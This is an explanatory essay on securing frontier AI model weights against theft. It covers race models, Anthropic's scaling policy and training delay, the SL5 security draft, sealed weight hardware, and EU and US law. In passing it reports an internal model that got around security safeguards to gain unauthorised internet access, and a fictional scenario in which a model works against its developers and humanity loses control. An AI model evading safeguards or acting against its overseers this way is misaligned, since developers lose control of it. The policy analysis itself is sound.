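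The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. Enmity, e, is 0 if a team doesn't care who wins and 1 if it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If every team knows every other team's capability, the most capable team wins, and its safety depends on the gap Δ between it and the second team:

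s = Δ / e, up to a maximum of 1

To overtake the leader, the second team would have to be less safe than the leader by more than Δ. Its chance of success would then be just below s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety. If it holds back, the leader's chance of success is worth s(1 − e) to it. The second team therefore holds back as long as s − Δ is no more than s(1 − e). This is true only when s is at most Δ / e, so a leader that wants to win can be no safer than Δ / e.

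Suppose each month of lead adds 0.1 to the gap. The chance of disaster is then:

| | Six-month lead (Δ = 0.6) | One-month lead (Δ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals who hate to lose (e = 1) | 40% | 90% |
| Rivals who mind half as much (e = 0.5) | 0% | 80% |

A theft that cuts the lead from six months to one month is very damaging in either row. It does even more harm when rivalry is milder, because without the theft the leader could have chosen complete safety.

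Armstrong and his co-authors were surprised to find that information also raises the danger. The table below uses their formulas with µ = 2.

| Chance of disaster | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to compensate, and a leader that knows a rival is close takes more risks to stay ahead. Ignorance is always safest in this model, but full information can be safer than private information if enmity is low and skipping precautions helps a team a lot.

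The model does not include theft, which would change several of its terms. A thief who copies the leader's weights closes most of the gap. A spy who only reads the leader's test results still learns how close the race is. A criminal group or state outside the race may become an extra team by stealing the weights, which usually increases the danger.

A developer may not know that its weights have been stolen. It would then keep taking the precautions that its old lead allowed, while the thief could skip precautions and win the race. If the developer finds out about the theft, it has a reason to drop its precautions too.

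The model is a rough guide at best. It assumes a single finish line, fixed capabilities and a winner who takes everything, whereas real companies release new AI systems every few months and can change course. It also assumes that each team must supply its own safety, although a thief who copies a well-trained AI system also gets some of its safety training.

### The theft in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, illustrates how theft could speed up a race. A leading American company called OpenBrain uses its own models to do AI research, and one of them speeds up the company's algorithmic progress by 50%. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal the weights of the next model. The US president responds by authorising cyberattacks on OpenBrain's Chinese rival, but these do little damage because China has already isolated many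 of its data centres.

Later that year, OpenBrain's staff find signs that a newer model is working against them. They have to decide whether to slow down while the Chinese project is only about two months behind. In one of the two endings, they do not slow down, and humanity loses control of its AI systems.

The scenario shows how a theft can affect a safety decision months later, when the company needs time it no longer has. It is fictional, so it gives no evidence that such a theft is likely.

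Kokotajlo has since told Rodriguez that security experts at major AI companies assume the Chinese Communist Party has probably already got into their systems and could take whatever it really wanted. The measures that might stop it would slow the companies down against competitors. This is second-hand evidence, and the experts may be assuming the worst to plan defences without having found an intruder. But the account agrees with what Anthropic has said publicly about its exposure to states.

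### Does pausing alone help?

Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company not to train or deploy models until it had adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. Anthropic dropped that commitment in version 3, arguing that if a careful developer paused alone, the least protected developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The company acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, and it repeated the argument in July.

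The argument against waiting assumes that rivals advance through their own work. If they advance by stealing from the careful developer, their progress depends on its training runs, so pausing slows them down too.

Suppose a careless rival would need six months to match the developer's next model by itself. If the developer trains now, the rival has a 40% chance of stealing the model and using it after one month. If we ignore training time, the rival gets the capability after an average of 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 6 = 4 months. If the developer first spends two months on security that cuts the chance of theft to 10%, the average becomes 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 6 = 5.7 months.

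The table also includes a case in which a second developer trains an equally good model now, with an independent 40% chance of losing it to the same rival.

| | Average time until the rival has the capability | Developer's average lead over the rival |
|---|---|---|
| One developer, trains now | 4.0 months | 4.0 months |
| One developer, waits two months | 5.7 months | 3.7 months |
| Two developers, both train now | 2.8 months | 2.8 months |
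| Two developers, one waits two months | 3.8 months | 1.8 months |

When the careful developer has the only model worth stealing, waiting delays the rival by 1.7 months and barely shortens the developer's lead. Anthropic's argument fails in this case. When the rival can steal an equal model elsewhere, waiting still delays it by a month, but the developer loses about a third of its lead. If the rival never steals anything, waiting gains the developer nothing and it loses the full two months.

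American frontier companies are usually close in capability, so the two-developer case probably applies most of the time. The one-developer case applies just after a company makes a large advance, which is also when its weights are most valuable to a thief.

Anthropic's position also depends on its being more careful than its rivals. In a comment under StanislavKrym's post, a reader named RogerDearnaley put this into numbers. If AI has about an 80% chance of going well when you build it quickly, and 60% when anyone else in the race does, stopping alone is a bad bet. The comparison leaves out theft. Suppose a theft would start a rushed race with only a 40% chance of going well. If t is the chance of theft, training now has the following chance of going well:

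80% × (1 − t) + 40% × t

This falls to 60% when t is 50%, at which point the more careful builder has no advantage. Every developer can also believe that it is the careful one, and if they all act on that, none of them will wait.

Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. The first is when it has, or is about to have, a model that could fully automate or dramatically speed up AI research, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. If Anthropic discovered that the model had been stolen, its obligation to delay could therefore end. If it didn't discover the theft, it would keep waiting even though it had already lost its lead. The second situation is when it has strong evidence that every competitor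 with a model this capable, or close to having one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic will then delay until its own measures reduce risk at least as much as theirs. In other situations, it would strongly consider pausing but does not commit to it.

Many people in the industry want someone else to slow all developers at once. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported in September that executives and researchers were urging governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint across the field. About 1,337 employees of Western AI companies have asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development, according to the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Harjas's proposal would likewise hold back every American company at once, which would remove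 the second American developer from the example but not a Chinese developer that builds its own models.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic unilaterally delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In the statement StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei said the delay was mainly to improve the security of the model's weights and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. He said that no security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the decision.

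The delay fits a change in Amodei's public position. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that not building AI could leave it to authoritarian powers and that building it too fast is reckless. It concluded that companies must slow down so that risk prevention has time to keep up. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because developers' choices change the odds. A developer can likewise lower the chance of theft before it trains a model.

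Six weeks is about a tenth to a quarter of the lead over Chinese models that Amodei describes, and a larger share of any lead over American rivals. It is enough time to tighten controls but far too little to reach SL5. The company was also working on alignment during those weeks, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the delay security alone would have justified.

One reader of StanislavKrym's post suspected that Anthropic had finished pre-training some models and would have used its chips for post-training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a false claim this public. That reply is reasonable, but it does not show that Anthropic gave up much by delaying.

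*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access. The delay was about controlling the model, so it is not an example of a developer waiting until it can protect its weights from theft.

### Four ways to hold back

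A developer can pause at several stages, and the effect on theft depends on the stage.

| Choice | Is there a new file to steal? | Effect on theft | What the developer gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not training the model | No | A thief can take only existing models and methods | The new model's benefits, and some of its lead |
| Training it without wide internal use | Yes | Fewer people, programs and copies give a thief a way in | The model's help with research |
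| Delaying its release | Yes | None on the stored weights | Sales, and benefits to the public |
| Training it only behind stronger security | Yes, but later | A theft is less likely to succeed | Time, and some research speed |

Delaying release prevents customers from misusing or distilling the model, but it does not stop anyone from stealing it. The weights are worth stealing as soon as training starts to produce useful results, and they are worth more to a thief before release. A developer that withholds a model because it is dangerous therefore needs better security than one that releases it, for as long as the model stays private.

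Limiting internal use helps more. A developer that gives the model to 20 researchers instead of 2,000 has fewer accounts to protect and fewer people who might betray it. But if the model can speed up AI research, much of its value comes from internal use, so a company in a race will be tempted to widen access.

Lotz reports that Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving future models. Amodei presents this as a small first step towards a speed limit on AI systems that build better versions of themselves. The wait does little against theft because the weights already exist, and a thief who took them on the first day could use the model for research before Anthropic did.

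Waiting for stronger security before training deals with theft most directly while keeping most of the model's benefits. The defences have to be ready before training starts because a large run keeps the weights on many thousands of chips for weeks or months. A company that trains first and improves its security before release leaves the weights exposed during training. If theft was the concern, Anthropic was right to delay pre-training rather than the launch.

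### What very tight security costs

Rules about approvals, copying and isolated rooms slow research. If they slow it by 10%, the developer loses 1.2 months of progress a year. Suppose a theft would shorten its lead by five months. The rules then preserve more lead than they use up only if they cut the annual chance of theft by more than 24 percentage points. If they slow research by 30%, the cut must exceed 72 points. This calculation leaves out the harm a thief could do with the model (L in the break-even formula). Including that harm makes much smaller reductions worthwhile.

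Secrecy also reduces scrutiny. In July 2026, Anthropic stopped promising to share its unredacted Risk Reports with all staff who have regular clearance and promised instead to share them with at least 200 employees. It said some information was sensitive enough to need tighter limits, especially as the company grew. This is sensible protection against spies, but it means fewer people can notice if the company has misjudged a risk. A developer can recover some of this scrutiny by letting outside reviewers see the full report. Anthropic requires this for its most capable models if the public version leaves out information that matters to the overall risk.

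When only a few people can use or inspect a very capable model, they gain power over their colleagues and perhaps over everyone else. Security designed only against outsiders would make this worse. For models that could automate AI research, Anthropic recommends that developers also restrict insiders, including the chief executive, so that none of them can get around the rules on using the model. Such controls are hard to enforce on the people who run the company.

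Rival states may also react badly to a project they cannot see into. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states would sabotage a rival that seemed close to dominating the world through AI. They would probably begin with spying and cyberattacks, and might eventually bomb data centres. The paper calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, agrees with one of its premises, that the approach of superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) threatens the power of everyone who is not building it.

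Very tight security could make this standoff less stable. A state whose spies can no longer see how far a project has got may assume the worst and attack early. If the same defences also block quiet cyberattacks, the state may think bombing is its only option.

The danger comes mainly from secrecy about progress, and a developer can guard its weights without hiding how capable they are. It could publish test results, or a government could let foreign inspectors see how large a project is, without making the weights easier to copy. Openness does have a drawback in the race model, where teams are less careful when they know a rival is close. But teams in that model cannot attack one another, and Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy can hinder trust and therefore agreements. If the teams are states that could bomb each other's data centres, openness about progress is probably worth the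 added pressure to race.

### Could theft balance power?

The forum post *increasing model weight security might incentivize racing* suggests that weak security gives states less reason to race if they expect the loser to steal the winner's model. The loser would soon catch up, so winning would be worth less and losing would do less harm. Better security would therefore give states more reason to race. The post presents this as one possible effect and does not claim that better security is harmful overall.

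The race model can test this idea. In the model, the leader's safety is Δ / e, where Δ is the gap between the leader and the follower and e is the enmity between them. The expectation of theft lowers Δ because the follower catches up, and lowers e because losing matters less. For the leader to stay as safe as before, enmity must fall by the same factor as the gap. If theft cuts the gap from 0.6 to 0.1, for example, enmity has to fall from 1 to about 0.17. Enmity might fall that far if a stolen copy actually made the two sides equal.

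Being able to steal a rival's model usually wouldn't remove a state's reason to race. A state with far fewer chips than its rival would remain weaker with the same model, so it would still have reason to fear losing. It also couldn't be sure in advance that the theft would succeed, and might race in case it failed. Any balance of power created by theft would include only states with skilled hackers, while everyone else would face two powerful states instead of one.

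A secret theft is also a poor deterrent, because the developer's government can't be deterred by a capability it doesn't know its rival has. The stolen copy gives criminals another place to steal the weights from. Two states that want a balance could agree to share some capabilities or to limit what they both train, without leaving their weights exposed to everyone else.

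## What would keep weights from a state, and who can require it?

To keep weights from the most capable states, a developer would need special buildings, chips and staff vetting that take years to prepare, and probably a government's help. An agreement between states could replace part of that protection. No law in force in the EU or the United States in December 2026 requires AI developers in general to be secure against such states.

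### What the SL5 Standard requires

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first draft dated March 2026, sets out requirements for stopping the top-priority operations of the most capable states. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, wrote it with help from security specialists at AI developers, data centre companies and government agencies. The Task Force wants developers to be ready by 2028 or 2029 to move to SL5 within six months of deciding to.

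The draft is an "overlay" on NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls. It reprints the government's text for each control it covers and adds what an AI developer would have to do. For example, one control in the catalogue requires two people to approve sensitive commands, and each organisation chooses which commands those are. The overlay adds that they should include operations on the weights, and that one of the two people must have the company's highest clearance. This first version covers only measures that take years to prepare.

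Under the draft, a developer trains and uses its most dangerous models on a network with no connection to the outside world. The weights stay in smaller, more isolated parts of that network called weight enclaves. Only code that the developer has tested and cryptographically signed may run in an enclave, so researchers cannot try out commands on a machine with access to the weights. They can experiment more freely in the rest of the network.

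Hardware at the edge of each enclave limits how much data can leave it. The Task Force has not yet set the limit, but suggests saving capacity by keeping a model's reasoning inside the enclave and sending out only its answers. The connection in the earlier SL4 example was fast enough for about 16 users. If reasoning makes up nine-tenths of the model's output, the same connection could serve about 160.

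The limit also makes it hard to train one model across several sites. Each enclave has to be in a single building, and staff would have to carry anything too large for the connection on encrypted drives. The Task Force says this might make multi-site training impossible, and is asking for ideas. One possibility is for each site to train separately and exchange results by courier once a day.

The buildings follow the rules for rooms where US intelligence agencies keep their most sensitive secrets. Walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier, normally without windows. People enter through a small chamber with interlocking doors, and may not bring in phones or other wireless devices. Computers give off faint radio signals that a spy can pick up and interpret, so the racks that process the weights need shielding that cuts the power of these signals by a factor of ten billion (100 decibels).

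An AI chip normally has to decrypt the weights to calculate with them, so the draft requires chips that keep the rest of the computer out of their memory, encrypt what they send to one another, and resist physical tampering. Current chips do not fully meet these requirements. For example, the memory protection in Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on the computer's main processor, and commercial security designs do not cover physical attacks. Chip makers also have no established way to stop an attacker from combining several permitted operations to extract the weights.

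Staff would fall into five levels of sensitivity. Only people at the highest level could enter the protected areas without an escort, and at least two of them would have to be there at all times. Everyone would fill in a disclosure form modelled on the one for US security clearances. At the higher levels, the company would interview the employee and their references, require them to report foreign contacts and travel, and screen them again about once a year. The Task Force doubts that a private company can vet people thoroughly enough on its own, and notes that laws in California and Illinois may restrict how closely it can monitor staff.

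A company cannot add most of these measures at the last minute. Chip makers have to design in security features before manufacturing starts, and builders have to install shielding during construction. A developer that wants the option of SL5 in 2028 has to start paying before it knows whether it will need that level of security.

Even that schedule may be too slow. The Task Force designed SL5 mainly for companies close to automating AI research, and cites OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028, a year before the date implied by RAND's 2024 estimate of five years. Amodei described the lead over Chinese models as rarely more than 6 to 12 months, so a switch that took the full six months would also use up at least half of it. A developer would therefore have to make the switch before training the model it wants to protect.

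The draft also lets a company's own chief security officer or site manager certify that a building meets the requirements. The Task Force lists the value of such a certificate as an open question. A government that made SL5 compulsory would need its own inspectors.

### Hardware that never releases the weights

*AI Security Priorities* develops RAND's idea of a sealed device that holds a model and answers requests but cannot release the weights. The paper calls this device a secure weight module. Existing confidential computing protects weights inside an ordinary AI chip, but it relies on dozens of hardware and software components, and a flaw in any of them can expose the weights. If each of 30 components has an independent 1% chance of a serious flaw, the chance of at least one such flaw is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%. A secure weight module would replace these components with a single, much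 simpler device.

Engineers still have to design or build most of the parts.

| Part | What it would do | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Inference-only chip | Run the model but nothing else, with the weights in memory that can be written only once | A chip fast enough for large models, with no path for the weights to leave |
| Restricted interface | Limit what each answer reveals about the weights | A body of theory like the one behind existing devices for secret keys |
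| Tamper-resistant casing | Detect an intruder and erase the contents | Protection against states, which leading firms expect to take 18 months to 4 years |
| Keys and updates | Prove that a module is genuine and let its owner fix flaws | A decision about who holds the keys |

A complete module is probably several years from production. The agenda suggests that it should slow the model by less than 10%, because developers would be reluctant to use a module that slowed it much more.

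The interface matters because every answer reveals something about the model. If a model chooses each token from a vocabulary of 100,000, naming the chosen token conveys at most log₂(100,000), or about 17 bits of information. Some services also report how likely each possible token was. Reporting this for the whole vocabulary, at 16 bits per probability, would convey up to 1.6 million bits. To reveal less, a module could return only the chosen token or a few likely ones, add some random noise, and withhold the model's reasoning.

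These limits would slow distillation but not prevent it, because a rival can learn from ordinary answers. The module also protects a model only after training, because training constantly changes the weights and write-once memory cannot be changed. The developer would still need something like the SL5 enclaves during training.

### Why a company would need a government

A company using its own money could reach SL3 in about a year and SL4 in two to three years, according to the timetable the agenda takes from RAND's security framework. SL5 also needs active support from national security agencies.

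Governments have legal powers and secret knowledge that companies lack. A government can investigate a job applicant's finances and foreign contacts in depth, and sometimes prosecute applicants who lie about them. Its counterintelligence officers may know which foreign spies are trying to recruit a company's staff. It can also test the company's defences with methods that only states have. The agenda says no commercial service can fully imitate the most capable states. Some equipment is also restricted. For example, only the US government and its contractors can buy the strongest class of network encryption device certified by the NSA.

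Money is the other part of the reason, since each extra layer of protection costs more while most of the benefit goes to people outside the company. The agenda therefore suggests that governments share the cost, offer tax incentives, or promise to buy from developers that reach a verified level of security. It also suggests giving developers access to secure computing sites run by the US Department of Energy, which already protects nuclear secrets.

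The case for government help is strong for vetting and testing, where a company has no good substitute. It is weaker for buildings and chips, which a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars could pay for itself. Government help also brings officials closer to the weights. RAND's security levels do little to protect a model from the developer's own government, and a company that relies on that government for buildings, guards and clearances would find it even harder to refuse a demand for the model.

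### Could an agreement replace some security?

In version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic separates its own plans from what it recommends for every frontier developer. It recommends security at roughly SL4 when a model reaches either of two thresholds:

- It could take the place of the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons, with effects comparable to COVID-19 or worse.
- It could fully automate the work of top research teams, or speed it up dramatically, in fields that affect the balance of power, such as weapons, energy and AI itself.

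For a model that could only help people with basic scientific training to make known weapons, Anthropic recommends precautions against opportunistic theft.

Anthropic does not promise to reach SL4 alone. Its own plan for the second threshold includes "moonshot" research into much stronger security and a complete record of its AI development, which AI systems would search for threats.

The recommended security level for automated research, SL4, looks too low, and SL5 would fit better. Anthropic says developers should be able to argue that a theft would not help anyone cause a catastrophe, including people backed by the most powerful states. But SL4 does not reliably stop those states when the theft is a top priority for them, and the SL5 Task Force says automated AI research is the main reason to build SL5.

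Anthropic's recommendation makes more sense if the most powerful states have agreed to a common safety regime. Under the clause mentioned earlier, members of a credible regime that enforces Anthropic's recommendations would not have to treat one another as threats to their weights. If the US and China were both members, developers in each country could prepare for weaker attackers, and SL4 might be enough.

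An agreement can lower the chance that a state tries to steal a model, while security lowers the chance that it succeeds. Suppose a state has a 50% chance of trying and, if it tries, a 60% chance of succeeding against SL4, which makes the chance of theft 30%. SL5 might cut the chance of success to 10%, and so the chance of theft to 5%. A developer that stayed at SL4 would need an agreement that cut the chance of an attempt to about 8% (5% / 60%) to get the same result. That is a lot to expect from an agreement between rivals, especially if neither is likely to notice the other cheating.

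Anthropic's clause could still work if members sometimes stole models from one another, because the reasoning behind it depends mostly on how they would use a stolen model. A member that stole a model would have to follow the same safety rules as the developer, so the theft should cause less harm. It would also have to protect its copy at roughly SL4, which would make that copy harder for criminals to steal.

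This reasoning holds better for biological weapons than for automated research. Every government has reason to fear a pandemic, and a careful member with a stolen copy adds little to the danger. But a model that automates research could give one state a large military advantage over another, even if the state runs the model carefully. An agreement on safety would not settle who gets that advantage, so members would still have reason to steal weights and to guard their own.

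Members would also need a way to check that others were keeping their promises. The agenda suggests that secure weight modules could help, because a state could use them to prove that a model runs only on approved devices. An agreement would then depend on some of the same hardware as SL5.

Threatening to retaliate is another way to discourage an attempt. The experts consulted for the agenda ranked a national deterrence strategy as their top priority. The US government has not said how it would respond if a state stole a private company's weights, so a foreign government may expect to get away with it. A threat works only if the victim finds out about the theft and can identify the thief. According to the agenda, the US can usually identify who is behind a major cyberattack but has more trouble proving it in public.

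### European and state law

The EU's AI Act requires "adequate" cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models and for the computers and buildings that house them, but it does not name a security level. The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply. A developer that signs the Code has to state which attackers its security should stop, including non-state outsiders, insiders, and any others it expects. An earlier draft set SL3 as a minimum, but the final version lets each developer choose the level.

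The Code therefore covers states only if the developer expects them to attack, though a leading developer would find it hard to argue that it doesn't expect this. The Code exempts any model less capable than one whose weights are free to download. This fits the break-even formula, since q, the chance that a thief could get the capability anyway, is close to 1 for such a model.

The European Commission's AI Office enforces these rules, and the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code. Meta refused, so it has to show in another way that it complies with the Act.

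California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a plan for protecting unreleased weights from insiders and outsiders, and to follow it. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. A security team of about 100 people, which RAND recommends for SL4, would cost a developer more than that each year.

SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the California government, but a theft of weights counts as one only if it leads to death or injury. A developer that discovers that an intelligence agency has quietly stolen its weights may therefore have no duty under this law to tell anyone. Signatories of the EU Code have to report a theft of weights to the AI Office whether or not it has hurt anyone.

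New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor and the legislature agreed on amendments that brought it close to California's law, but it gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. It also requires a plan rather than a particular level of security.

These state laws may not last. According to the law firm Pillsbury, members of both parties in Congress released a draft bill in June 2026 that would create a federal framework for AI and temporarily override some state AI laws.

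### US federal law

The federal law that comes closest to setting a required level of security is US Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), part of the annual defence act. It orders the Secretary of Defense to write a security framework for the AI systems the department acquires, explicitly including their weights. The framework must cover theft and the risks from insiders and suppliers. Its strictest requirements, for the systems that most interest skilled attackers, must give protection similar to that of the government's own national security systems. The Secretary must also weigh the framework's security benefits against how much it would slow AI development.

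Defence contractors that develop, store or host these systems will have to follow the framework. The legal publisher Mondaq reports that the framework will become part of the department's contracting rules and its certification programme for contractors, so someone other than the developer could check compliance. But a company can avoid the rules by not selling to the department. The law also covers only what the department acquires, so it may not cover the model most worth stealing, a developer's newest internal one.

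*Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, a White House executive order of 2 June 2026, sets no security level for developers' weights. It directs officials to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could let the government examine a model with advanced hacking abilities for up to 30 days before the developer gives it to other partners. The government would have to protect the model while it had access. The order also rules out using the framework to create compulsory licences for new models.

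The public may never learn whether the voluntary framework covers theft. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the government has no plans to publish the framework. Only a select group of companies would know the details. A company could not use the framework to show the public or its competitors that its weights are secure.

### Export controls

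Export controls limit what a developer can lawfully send abroad. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, but the Trump administration never enforced it. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says the rule is under a policy of non-enforcement, while another law firm, Wilson Sonsini (2026), says the government rescinded it in 2025 and was expected to replace it. Either way, the rule was not restricting weight exports in mid-2026.

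The government briefly went further in June 2026. A letter from the Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, could use the company's two most powerful models. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone on 12 June. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) write in *Sovereign by necessity?* that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning.

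The legal basis was uncertain, and one of Anthropic's customers sued. Mayer Brown notes that the department had said in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests it may not already have had that power.

On 26 June the department exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. It withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying "a license is no longer required".

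Neither control would have done much to prevent theft, because stealing the weights is already a crime and a spy would ignore a licence requirement too. A licence rule could help indirectly by discouraging developers from keeping copies in poorly protected foreign data centres. It could also reduce the number of foreign employees with access, but nationality is a poor predictor of who will betray a company, and losing those employees would slow its research. The June letter dealt mainly with misuse by customers. It was reportedly prompted by a way around the models' safeguards, and it did not affect how well Anthropic protected the weights.

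### Do the rules reach the developer most likely to lose its weights?

Because a thief can pick the least secure developer, rules help most if they set a minimum that this developer has to meet.

| Rule | What it requires for weights | Who checks | Whom it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | "Adequate" security, with a stated list of attackers for those who sign the Code | The AI Office | Developers of the most capable models on the EU market |
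| California's SB 53 | A published plan that the developer follows | The state's attorney general | Large frontier developers |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same, from January 2027 | State officials | Large frontier developers |
| Section 1513 | A level, which for the most sensitive systems is similar to that of national security systems | The Defense Department | Its contractors, for systems it acquires |
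| Executive order of June 2026 | Nothing public | Nobody outside the government | Developers that volunteer |
| Export controls | No security level | The Commerce Department | Developers that send controlled models abroad |

The EU's rules come closest to a general minimum, because they apply to foreign companies and allow large fines. A regulator could decide that "adequate" means SL3 or SL4 for a particular model. But the AI Act applies to models that developers place on the EU market, so it may not cover a model that a company trains and uses only for its own research.

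California's law covers unreleased weights and applies to large developers whether or not they sign anything. But a company with poor security can comply by describing a modest plan and following it. Having to publish the plan may embarrass such a company into doing better, but it can also keep the plan vague, which makes it easier to comply with.

Section 1513 sets the highest standard but has the narrowest reach. In the earlier example of four developers with equal models, most of the remaining risk came from the one that did not improve its security. If that developer has no defence contracts, the law would leave this risk in place. Even a contractor might keep one copy of a model on a well-guarded government system and another on an ordinary commercial one, where it would be easier to steal.

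A government could close these gaps by making a verified level of security a condition of selling or using the most capable models. *AI Security Priorities* lists this as one option, and also calls for independent audits and for government teams that try to break in. Three of its authors work for Irregular, a company that sells such tests to AI developers and would gain from the recommendations, as they disclose. But outside checks are needed whether or not one trusts their judgement, because a minimum standard has little effect if the least secure company can decide for itself whether it complies.
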